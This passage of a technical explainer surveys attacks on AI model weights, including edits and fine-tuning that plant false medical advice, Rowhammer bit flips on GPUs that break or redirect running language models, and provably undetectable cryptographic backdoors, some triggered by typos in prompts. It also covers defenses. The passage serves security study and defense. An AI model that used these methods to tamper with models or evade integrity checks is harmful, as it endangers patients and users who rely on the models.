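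Rank-one editing changes a model's output about one subject, whereas this training changed the models' responses to patients in general. The bad advice also came with justifications drawn from the patient's notes, which makes it more convincing than a bare false fact. Fine-tuning needs many more examples than rank-one editing, but it doesn't require direct access to the weights. The team used a commercial fine-tuning service to alter GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not publish.

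Yang, Jin and colleagues describe the effect on general medical ability as minor or absent. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the GPT-4o trained to discourage vaccination scored 78.9%, compared with 81.9% for the version trained on clean examples. The version trained to order unnecessary tests scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart. But on PubMedQA, which asks about research papers, training on the drug combination lowered the score from 67.7% to 61.2%, a drop too large to attribute to chance alone. A hospital with only the altered model would have no clean score for comparison.

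The harmful training also left larger values in the LoRA weights of Llama-3.3 70B, but an inspector would again need a clean model for comparison. Rewording the user's question reduced the attack's success on GPT-4o by an average of 43 percentage points. An attacker can prepare for this by training on reworded questions. After such training, rewording reduced the attack's success by about 10 points on GPT-4o and did not reduce it on Llama-3.3 70B.

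### Whether later fine-tuning removes an edit

Han and colleagues warn that a false fact in a base model could carry over to the medical chatbots that others fine-tune from it. Cheng and colleagues tested how well edits survive fine-tuning. They edited models with methods that can insert many facts at once, including MEMIT, a successor to ROME, and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated reasoning questions. They did not test ROME itself.

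The share of edits that survived fine-tuning varied widely. After MEMIT inserted 100 facts into GPT-J, 99% of the edits worked. Fine-tuning all the weights left 98% working, and LoRA left 89%. In Llama 2, the success rate started at 86% and fell to 23% after full fine-tuning but only to 76% after LoRA. Neither a hospital that fine-tunes a model nor an attacker who has tampered with it can therefore be sure whether a false fact will survive.

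Fine-tuning only the edited layers removed more of the edits than ordinary fine-tuning did. In one test on Llama 2 with another editing method, it reduced the edits' success rate from 96% to 66%, while the rate after ordinary fine-tuning was 98%. However, the model also scored lower on the new task, 65% instead of 82%, and the customer would need to know which layers the attacker had edited.

Removing a false answer does not always bring back the true one. Cheng and colleagues edited a model to change its answer for one person's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London. If the same happened with a drug dose, fine-tuning could replace the attacker's wrong dose with another wrong dose.

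### Finding and reversing an edit from the weights

A rank-one edit can be recognizable in a model's weights because it makes one association much stronger than the model's ordinary ones. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used this to undo edits without the original weights. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, which a standard calculation can sort from largest to smallest. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix had almost the same direction as the change ROME had made. In newer models, the edit was spread over several of the largest pieces.

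The team deleted up to 15 of the largest pieces and checked the model's answers. Llama 3 then gave the false answer in 6% of cases and its original answer in 80%. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 26% and 63%. The repaired Llama 3 did about as well as the edited version on six tests of general ability.

Deleting the pieces also helps show whether someone has edited the matrix. Across 16 versions of the matrix, with 0 to 15 pieces deleted, an unedited GPT-J continued the same ordinary text in 1.37 different ways on average, compared with 2.46 for an edited one. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.36 and 1.84.

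Youssef and colleagues also trained part of a model on 600 edited matrices to name the false answer that each edit had inserted. It was right for 91% to 99% of new ROME edits, depending on the model. An investigator could use this method to find out what the attacker wanted users to believe.

These methods suit single edits made with known techniques, and an attacker who expects them could try to make the edit less prominent. Mao and colleagues report that classifiers detect ROME edits with high accuracy but do not generalize well to unfamiliar editing methods. *Position* (2025), a paper on the dangers of model editing, adds that edits made using a second neural network remain hard to detect. If a trusted copy of the original model exists, it is simpler to compare the two files, as Han and colleagues suggest, and restore the original.

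### Easier routes to medical misinformation

Spreading false medical claims doesn't require altering a model's weights. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (Nan, 2026) reviews several easier ways, including fabricated videos of doctors, and notes that ordinary chatbots invent medical details without any attacker. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies false claims planted in training data. An attacker can also put the falsehood in a document that the model reads. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a test of 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing health misinformation. According to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, the models were especially likely to accept invented medical information when it appeared in a hospital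 discharge note.

Yang, Jin and colleagues' results also support the objection. Their hidden instruction worked about as well as fine-tuning and took only a sentence or two to write, so editing weights is a poor use of effort for someone who wants to mislead the general public.

Tampering is more worrying when doctors rely on a model that their hospital has tested and approved. Han and colleagues note that well-informed users know chatbots make mistakes and may check other sources, but clinicians short of time may not. Approval gives them a further reason to trust the answer. Nan notes that US regulators require evidence of safety and effectiveness for certain AI systems that influence clinical decisions, while consumer chatbots mostly fall outside those rules. That evidence applies to the version the developer tested, so approval offers little assurance if someone later edits the weights.

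An edit is also harder for an administrator to spot than a hidden instruction, because the instruction is readable text and the edit is a change to millions of numbers. The edit affects everyone who uses that copy of the model and lasts until someone repairs or replaces it. A drug company employee who wanted doctors to prefer one product would need only a small, consistent bias, which would be harder to notice than an absurd claim.

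Connecting the model to a medical database would help because the software could check each answer against current guidelines. Han and colleagues recommend this but warn that the searches can give inconsistent results and that a manipulated model might still direct users to the wrong information. The check is safer if separate software compares the answer with the source and doctors can open the source themselves.

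The studies by Han and colleagues and by Yang, Jin and colleagues were laboratory tests, and neither team documents harm to a patient. Han and colleagues tested only a controlled set of facts in models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The lack of documented harm is only mildly reassuring, because a doctor who got an incorrect dosage figure from an altered model would probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake.

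## Bit flips in the memory of a running model

Comparing a model file with a trusted copy reveals a rank-one edit, but weights can also change after that check. To run a model, a server copies the weights from the file into memory, usually on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. The copy may stay there for weeks. An attacker who alters only this copy leaves the file and its hash unchanged. Restarting the model reloads the correct weights, which ends the attack but also destroys the evidence.

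### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row dozens of times a second. When a program accesses any data in a row, the chip activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. A single activation is harmless, but if a program activates the same row thousands of times before the next refresh, a bit in a neighboring row can flip. An attacker can do this without permission to access the neighboring row, which may hold another user's data.

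Researchers demonstrated Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory in 2014. Manufacturers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh the neighboring rows early. These circuits can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers overwhelm them by accessing many decoy rows as well.

GPUs were a harder target because their memory responds more slowly and NVIDIA, the main manufacturer, does not publish the memory's layout. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first successful attack on a separate GPU. Their target was the RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The weakest cells they found flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row.

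### Why one bit can matter so much

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent E, and ten give a fraction F:

weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

The weight 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, which is binary for 14, and a fraction of zero, so the formula gives 2^−1, or 0.5. If the first exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses this example and compares it with other flips of the same weight. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the last fraction bit gives 0.500488, which would make almost no difference.

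Flipping the first exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies a typical weight by 65,536. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs of about 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.05, for a sum of about 50. If a flip raises one weight to about 3,277, that weight contributes far more than the other 999 together. The unit's output then depends almost entirely on one input, and the error passes to every later layer.

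The damage depends on the number format. Language models often use BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, in which the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Numbers that large can make the program fail with an error. In a model quantized to eight-bit integers, every stored value stays between −128 and 127, so a random flip usually does less harm.

### Ruining image models with GPUHammer

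Lin and colleagues (2025) found eight bits they could flip in four banks, or sections, of the A6000's memory. They had switched off the card's error correction, as some users do to save memory and time. They then used four of these bits to attack five image models with 16-bit weights, which sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories.

For each cell and model, the researchers made 50 attempts and reported the worst result. They moved the model to a different position in memory each time so that the weak cell held part of a different weight. One flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, from 80.26% to 0.02%. Random guessing would score about 0.1%. The other four models started between 57% and 77% and also fell to 0.1% or less.

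Only two of the four cells caused this damage, because only those two matched the first exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. The other two matched fraction bits and never lowered any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. A weak cell always affects the same bit position, whichever weight is stored there, because each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and the weights line up with the memory's bytes. None of the eight cells matched the first exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack did little to models in that format.

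With a cell in the right position, the models lost more than 99% of their accuracy on average within eight attempts. This is effective sabotage, but the operator would probably soon notice that the model was getting almost everything wrong and restart it.

### From single weights to the whole memory

Three attacks from the spring of 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, went after a more valuable target, the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. A bit flip in the right place gives the attacker's program access to memory it should not be able to reach. *GPUBreach* (2026) explains that the attacker can then read and write anything in the GPU's memory. That could include the weights of another user's model and the private records that model is processing. The attacker could also make a precise edit, such as a rank-one edit, without needing a weak memory cell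 at every weight they change.

These attacks could also spread from the GPU to the host computer and give the attacker full administrator control (root access). A hardware unit called the IOMMU, which limits the main memory a GPU can reach, blocked this step in the first two attacks. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

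Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits alongside the data, still stopped all three. On the A6000, one check byte protects each 16 bytes, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. The early attacks flipped so few bits that two rarely fell within the same 16 bytes.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, overcame this protection in August 2026. Earlier attacks had divided their accesses about equally between the row beside the target and the decoys. GPUThor concentrates on the row beside the target and accesses the decoys just enough to keep the protective circuit occupied. The number of flips rose enormously:

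| Attack | GPU | Bit flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

At these rates, two or three flips sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. When the team turned on ECC on their own A6000 and attacked four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. In the missed case, three flipped bits produced the same check result as a single error in a fourth bit. The circuit flipped that fourth bit, which had been right, and reported the error as corrected.

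An attacker could also use the detected errors. The GPU shuts down every program about 10 milliseconds after such an error, and until then a program can use the corrupted page table. The team gained root access to the host computer through detected errors when the IOMMU was off, and through the silent error even when it was on. Finding suitable cells took about four days, and taking control of the memory then took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the whole attack took about a minute.

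Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that the GPUThor attack gains root access on an A6000 with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported the same result for all four cards tested, but the cloud provider that supplied the other three did not let the team turn ECC on. The A5000 is probably vulnerable too, since it produced the most double flips and the only triple flips in the tests without ECC. The team attacked page tables and did not go on to alter an AI model, but someone with that much control could change any weight in memory.

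### Which GPUs are affected

The four cards in the GPUThor tests belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation and use GDDR6 memory. Schneier on Security reports that GeForge also flipped 1,171 bits in an RTX 3060, a consumer card. GPUThor produced no flips in several other GPUs, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090, but the team tested only one gigabyte of memory on each, and a better technique might still succeed. In the same four-bank test on the A6000, GPUHammer found 22 flips and GPUThor found 57,247.

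The largest AI models mostly run on data-center GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. GPUHammer caused no flips in an A100, and GPUThor caused none in an A30, both of which use HBM. Neither team tested the newer H100. Laboratory tests with special equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations. Many newer chips also have built-in error correction, which can protect against single flips but also hide them from researchers. The two teams' results therefore do not rule out an attack that flips bits in HBM on a working GPU.

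NVIDIA's advice covers more products than have been successfully attacked. In July 2025, after GPUHammer, the company recommended ECC for cards from its Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations, according to Mezha.Media. It issued another notice on August 21, 2026, shortly before GPUThor was published. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among researchers, referred its members to this guidance. It told them to check that ECC was on where available and that the IOMMU was actively restricting access. It also warned that a driver update alone would not fully solve the problem.

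ECC is still worth using even though GPUThor can defeat it. Four banks of the A6000 had 57,247 flips with ECC off, but only 95 errors got past correction in the four-bank test with ECC on.

### Breaking a language model with one flip

Language models have hundreds of times as many weights as typical image models, so one might expect them to tolerate a single error. Guo and colleagues (2025) showed that a carefully chosen flip can still ruin one. To find it, they estimated the damage from each possible flip:

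estimated damage = size of the gradient × size of the change in the weight

The search considered only flips that left the weight within the normal range for its layer, which avoids numerical errors and means a scan for unusually large weights would find nothing. It then tested the 100 most promising flips on the model. A shortcut reduced the number of weights the search had to score in Qwen3-14B from 14.8 billion to 15,569, so finding a damaging bit took tens of minutes.

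The team tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on the multiple-choice test MMLU. In BF16, the models scored between 53% and 77% before the attack and zero after one bit flip. Random guessing would score 25%, so the models were probably no longer producing usable answers. Most of the eight-bit versions also failed after one flip, but Gemma3-12B failed only after five when the attack could change only its eight-bit weights.

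These results come from changing bits in software, so they don't account for the difficulty of flipping a specific bit in physical memory. The search found 52 single-bit flips that could each ruin Llama 3.1 8B's performance on MMLU. The model has about 128 billion bits, so a random flip would almost certainly miss all 52. A successful attack would also be obvious to users.

### Changing chosen answers

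*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), a more deceptive attack by the same researchers, made language models give false answers to two chosen questions while still answering many others correctly. After three flips, the BF16 version of Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Mount Chimborazo as the world's highest mountain. The other two models needed between 7 and 14 flips. A rank-one edit changes far more weights than an attacker could alter one flip at a time, so the attack had to find a few bits that would have a similar effect when flipped.

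In the main tests, all the flips were in the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. The score is the sum of the layer's inputs, each multiplied by a weight for that token. In Llama 3.1 8B, at the point where the model should begin "George Washington", the token "George" scored 26.4 and "John" scored 17.4. An attacker who wants the answer "John Adams" must close a gap of 9. Suppose one input to the layer is 20 for this question but only 0.2 for most others. A flip that raises that input's weight for "John" by 0.5 adds 10 to the token's score for this question, which is enough to change the answer, but only 0.1 for most others.

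Few inputs separate questions so neatly, so the search also measures side effects. It gives each possible flip a score:

score = relative fall in the loss on the false answer − relative fall in accuracy on general questions

A flip that reduces the loss by 30% and accuracy by 5% scores 0.25. A flip that reduces the loss by 50% and accuracy by 40% scores only 0.10, even though it promotes the false answer more strongly. The paper describes choosing the flip with the lowest score, but the highest score is best under this formula, so the description probably contains a sign error.

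The table compares TFL with earlier attacks on the eight-bit version of Qwen3-8B. PrisonBreak is designed to remove a model's safety refusals, and SilentStriker to make its answers wrong but fluent. GenBFA and SBFA are designed only to break the model.

| Attack | Flips | Math problems correct | Trivia questions correct | Gives the chosen false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrisonBreak | 50 | 72% | 68% | No |
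| GenBFA | 50 | 0% | 0% | No |
| SilentStriker | 50 | 9% | 9% | No |
| SBFA | 1 | 0% | 29% | No |
| TFL | 4 | 81% | 48% | Yes |

After TFL, the model was still good at math, but it scored 20 percentage points lower on trivia than it did after PrisonBreak. If the tests are comparable, the original model probably scored at least as well as the PrisonBreak version, so TFL seems to have damaged its recall of many other facts. The gap was larger for Llama 3.1 8B.

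Plausible false answers were easier to insert than absurd ones. Making Qwen3-8B answer with the invented names "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips, compared with 4 for plausible answers, and reduced its trivia score to 32%. A believable wrong drug dose might therefore need fewer flips than an absurd one, though the researchers did not test medical questions.

Guo and colleagues (2026) report making the flips in real memory, unlike in the SBFA results. They used Rowhammer on a desktop computer with an Intel processor and 8 gigabytes of DDR3, an old type of memory, and did not hammer a GPU. Qwen3-8B needs about 16 gigabytes in BF16, so that computer could not have held the whole model in memory at once. The team may have loaded only part of it, such as the last layer. The hardware test is therefore weaker evidence than an attack on a complete running chatbot.

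### What the attacker needs

These attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the same GPU as the model, or on the same computer if the weights are in its main memory, so typing questions into a chatbot is not enough. An attacker may be able to do this when a cloud company divides a GPU's time among customers, or when a university lets many researchers use the same machine. An outsider could also gain this access through malicious code hidden in a downloaded model file.

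The attacker must also work out which addresses share a row or lie in neighboring rows. GPUHammer and GPUThor did this by measuring small differences in access times. Large blocks of GPU memory usually kept the same layout from one run to the next, so the measurements did not have to be repeated each time.

Next, the attacker must get the victim's weights stored on a weak cell. In the GPUHammer test, the attacker found a weak cell in their own memory and released that memory just before the victim's program allocated memory. The test used RAPIDS, a common memory manager that immediately reuses released memory. Other memory managers may reuse it later or less predictably.

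A targeted attack is harder because it must flip particular bits, each in the right direction. Guo and colleagues (2026) found about 5.5 million weak bits in their DDR3 memory, roughly half flipping from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0. Computers usually allocate memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, or 32,768 bits. If the weak bits were evenly spread, about 84 pages would have a weak bit at any given position that flips in the required direction. The attacker would have a reasonable choice of pages for each weight, though other weak bits on the same page could cause unwanted changes. At the rate GPUThor measured, a 48-gigabyte A6000 would also have about 5.5 million weak bits with ECC off.

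The searches behind SBFA and TFL also require white-box access, since they calculate gradients from the weights. With an open-weight model, an attacker can run the search on their own computer before attacking someone else's copy. A model that a company has fine-tuned and kept private is harder to target precisely. Crude damage does not require knowing the weights, because flipping the first exponent bit of almost any important weight may be enough.

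### Defenses and what they cost

ECC is the simplest defense on cards that support it. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that it slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. ECC also uses about 6.5% of the card's memory. For a hospital, stopping almost every single-bit flip is well worth the lost speed and memory.

With ECC, attempted tampering can become an outage, because an error that ECC cannot correct stops every program on the card until a reset. Lin and colleagues (2026) caused about one such error an hour on the A6000. If each recovery took 18 minutes, the server would be down for about five and a half hours a day.

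Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which may reveal an attack before it succeeds. They should investigate early because the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The researchers also recommend not sharing GPUs between customers and restricting untrusted GPU programs, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

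Where customers must share a GPU, some NVIDIA GPUs can give each customer a separate part of the memory, a feature called Multi-Instance GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode assigns whole GPUs to one customer. Both keep different customers' data out of the same memory bank, which blocks the GPUHammer attack on another customer's weights. The main drawback is that other customers cannot use one customer's spare memory or computing time. Separating customers also does not stop a malicious program that a customer runs on their own GPU.

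Operators can also check the weights repeatedly while the model is running. The most thorough method is to hash the weights in memory and compare the result with the hash of a trusted copy. The GPU usually reads nearly all of a standard language model's weights to generate each token, so a check adds about as much memory traffic as one extra token. For a model that generates 30 tokens a second, a check every minute would increase memory traffic by less than 0.1%, though calculating the hash takes additional time.

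A lighter check runs a fixed input through the model and compares the raw output scores with stored ones. Most damaging flips would change some of the scores, even if the final answer stayed the same. The comparison must allow for small rounding differences between runs, and one input may not reveal a change that affects only a few questions. LM-Fix is one tool designed for repeated integrity checks of language models.

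Users can still receive altered answers between checks. An attacker with root access to the host may also be able to disable the check or replace the stored hash. The reference hash and the program that decides whether the weights match should therefore be on a separate machine. Even then, the attacker might send back the hash of a clean copy, so the operator also needs to protect the process that reads the memory.

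## The proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

Hashing a model's weights reveals tampering only if there is a trusted version to compare them with. A bank that pays another company to train a model has no such version, because its only copy comes from that company. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in such a model. One kind of backdoor works in any model but is hidden only from people who cannot read the weights. The paper also describes a kind that people cannot detect even by reading every weight, but the proof covers only simple networks with random weights.

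The paper's example is a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. But the trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to get any application approved by making tiny changes, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The trainer can then sell this service to people the bank would have refused.

### What "undetectable" means

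Suppose an inspector receives a model and must decide whether it contains a backdoor. Cryptographers measure the inspector's success as an advantage:

advantage = | Pr("backdoored" when the model is backdoored) − Pr("backdoored" when it is honest) |

An inspector's advantage ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. A backdoor is undetectable if every inspector with a realistic amount of computing power has an advantage very close to 0. An inspector with unlimited computing power could try every possible key, so "undetectable" means the same as "unbreakable" does in encryption, which is that success would take far too long.

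The result also depends on whether the inspector has black-box or white-box access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box access in these proofs includes the training data as well as the weights.

### A trigger that testing cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple trigger. The trainer divides the bits of the input into, say, 64 groups and picks a secret string of 64 bits, one for each group. Each secret bit determines whether its group must contain an odd or even number of ones, and the backdoor activates only if every group meets its requirement. The trainer can make any input activate the backdoor by changing at most one bit per group.

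Someone who doesn't know the secret has a 1 in 2^64 chance of activating the backdoor with any one input. For a million random tests, the probability of finding it is about

1,000,000 × 2^−64 ≈ 5 × 10^−14

or 5 in 100 trillion. A billion tests a second for a year would raise it to only about 0.2%.

Testing cannot detect this trigger, but anyone who reads the weights can find the secret. Someone who collects enough altered applications can also work out the secret and start a competing service.

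### Why finding a difference would mean forging a signature

A digital signature solves the second problem. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. The signing key turns a message into a signature, a string of bits that depends on both the message and the key. Anyone can use the verification key to check that the signature fits the message, but without the signing key nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

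The trainer builds the backdoor as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model.
2. Create a pair of keys and keep the signing key.
3. Treat each input as three parts: the main content, one bit for the answer the trainer wants, and enough space for a signature. In a photograph, the signature can go in the least significant bits of the pixels, where nobody would see it.
4. Add a check that runs alongside the model. If the input contains a valid signature of its other two parts, the check overrides the model and gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

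The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the signing key would have forged a signature. Any practical way of telling the models apart by testing would therefore also be a practical way to forge signatures. For the same reason, the backdoor has practically no effect on the model's measured accuracy.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The signature also protects the trainer's sales of altered applications, since a customer who buys one cannot reuse its signature on a different application.

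However, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the signature check is in the weights, where an inspector can easily find it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe signature checks that fit into a four-layer network and look more natural, but they could not prove that these stay hidden. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version for image classification, but the signature check added considerable overhead.

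Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient steps never change it. The rebuilt network has so much redundancy that changing any single weight leaves the output the same, which makes every gradient zero. A customer would probably notice if fine-tuning did nothing, so a careful attacker would protect only the backdoor this way.

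### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box proof covers a method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer. The trainer picks that layer's weights at random and never adjusts them. Each unit multiplies the input x by its random weights g, adds a random number b and takes the cosine. Training sets only the output weights, a:

answer = sign of [ a₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + a₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + … ]

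A dishonest trainer can follow this procedure exactly, using the customer's own data, and tamper only with the random numbers. The trainer picks weights with a hidden pattern, so that adding a secret key to the input shifts each g·x by roughly a whole number plus one half, which reverses the sign of the cosine. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the unit outputs cos 36°, or 0.81. If the key adds 3.5, the total is 3.6 and the output is −0.81. Because every unit changes sign, the sum does too, which turns a rejection into an approval.

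To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to distinguish truly random weights from weights with the hidden pattern, a problem known as Continuous Learning With Errors. Earlier researchers had shown that it is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same lattice problems. Most cryptographers believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

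Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. In the backdoored network, the weights vary slightly more in one secret direction, which involves only a few of the inputs. The proof assumes that finding such a direction, a problem called sparse PCA, is hard.

A customer could therefore get mathematical proof in an audit that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the customer must also control the random numbers used in training, either by supplying them or by generating them jointly with the trainer.

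This type of backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version because the same key works for every input. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. In the random Fourier version, outsiders don't need the key because they can efficiently find alterations that work better than the trainer's, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

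### What the proof leaves open for ordinary networks

The white-box theorems do not cover ordinary trained networks, including today's language models. Training adjusts the weights in many layers, and nobody has an exact description of the resulting distribution of weights. The proof needs such a description because it shows that the backdoored weights look like a sample from the distribution that honest training produces.

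The theorems show only that some backdoors are undetectable. They do not show that Tanveer's edit of Phi-2 or the rank-one edits that insert false facts are undetectable, and scanners can find many actual backdoors.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to networks in general, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand how. A company might use it to protect trade secrets. The proof assumes a particularly strong kind, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

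The trainer converts the network into a circuit of logical operations, adds a backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The backdoor stores a long number that a standard generator produced from a short secret seed, and it activates when the input contains the seed. If the seed has 64 bits and the number has 128, there are 2^64 seeds but 2^128 possible numbers, so the probability that a truly random number has a matching seed is at most 2^−64.

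The proof uses an intermediate model in which the stored number is truly random. That number almost certainly has no matching seed, so the model's backdoor can never activate. An inspector cannot distinguish the intermediate model from the backdoored model, because the generator's numbers look random. The inspector cannot distinguish it from the honest model either, because both give the same answer to every input and obfuscation hides all other differences. The inspector therefore cannot tell the backdoored model from the honest one.

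In the language-model version, the seed switches the system from an honest model to a malicious one. The attacker hides the seed in the wording of a prompt, for example by spelling a word correctly for 0 and using a common typo for 1. A prompt with 64 such words could carry a 64-bit seed. This version has no signature, so anyone who learned the seed could reuse it.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues say that this type of obfuscation is far from practical. Developers of open-weight models also normally publish ordinary weights, so an obfuscated model would look suspicious. A second language model could destroy the trigger by correcting typos before the prompt reaches the backdoored one, though Kalavasis and colleagues expect that an attacker could adapt.

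### Attempts to cover trained networks

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues worked with models closer to the ones people use. They altered the last layers of trained image classifiers by shifting some weights in secret directions and covering the shifts with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the model. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

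The team proved that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient inspector can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean copy with similar noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that normal training would not produce this noisy copy. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the copy gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector would have to accept it as clean. But a hospital that could recognize unexplained noise in a model's weights could reject any model that had it, though it would also turn away a few harmless models. Anyone who knew how well the clean model performed could also take the drop in accuracy as a warning.

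Eggen and colleagues put a backdoor in similar image models by strengthening a direction that each model had already learned to use for telling two categories apart, rather than by adding noise. The backdoor barely affected accuracy and survived five defenses. They conjecture that it is undetectable in practice but have not proved it.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for some deep networks, which holds even against inspectors with unlimited computing power. The first layer must have random weights that training never changes and must compress the input into far fewer numbers. Their backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could cause a recognition system to report a false match. The trainer picks a secret vector and chooses random weights that nearly cancel it out. For example, a unit with weights (0.5, −1.2, 0.7) gives zero for the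 vector (1, 1, 1), so adding that vector to any input leaves the unit's output unchanged.

In a test with 100 inputs and 30 units, the secret vector produced an output of about 3 × 10^−10, while the best of three search methods found a vector that reached only 0.13. How well the backdoor hides depends on the compression. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the inspector's advantage is at most

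√(number of units in the first layer ÷ number of inputs)

With 100 units and a million inputs, this is 0.01. In the team's image experiment, with 256 units and 784 pixels, it is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little for a network of that size.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. Their approach is to work out each answer from the model's answers to other, random questions.

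Suppose the correct output is always three times the input, but a backdoored model answers 100 when the input is 7. The defender picks a random number, such as 5, and asks the model about 12 (7 + 5) and 5. The model answers 36 and 15, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The defender avoids the attacker's false answer by never asking about 7 itself. Repeating this with other random numbers and combining the results protects against an occasional wrong answer.

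Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proved that methods of this kind work when the correct answers closely follow a linear or polynomial formula. For a class of yes-or-no tasks that includes shallow decision trees, the methods can produce a complete clean model. The defender does not need to see the weights or trust the trainer. But the guarantee depends on the task's structure, and no one knows of a suitable formula for diagnosing patients or answering questions in ordinary language. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary.

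The 2022 paper proposed a more general remedy of adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the answers. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) add that a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers to all inputs near a chosen one, in which case averaging returns the wrong answer.

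### Backdoors that quantization activates

An attacker can also get past an inspection without cryptography by planting a backdoor that only quantization activates, like those Smith and Ingram describe. Rounding usually moves some weights up and others down, so the effects largely cancel out, but an attacker can choose weights whose rounding errors add up.

Suppose a trigger sets ten inputs of a unit to 1. Each input has a weight of 0.06, and the unit's bias is −0.8. The total is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the unit stays inactive. If quantization rounds each weight to the nearest tenth, the weights become 0.1 and the total becomes 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the unit activates and can set off the backdoor.

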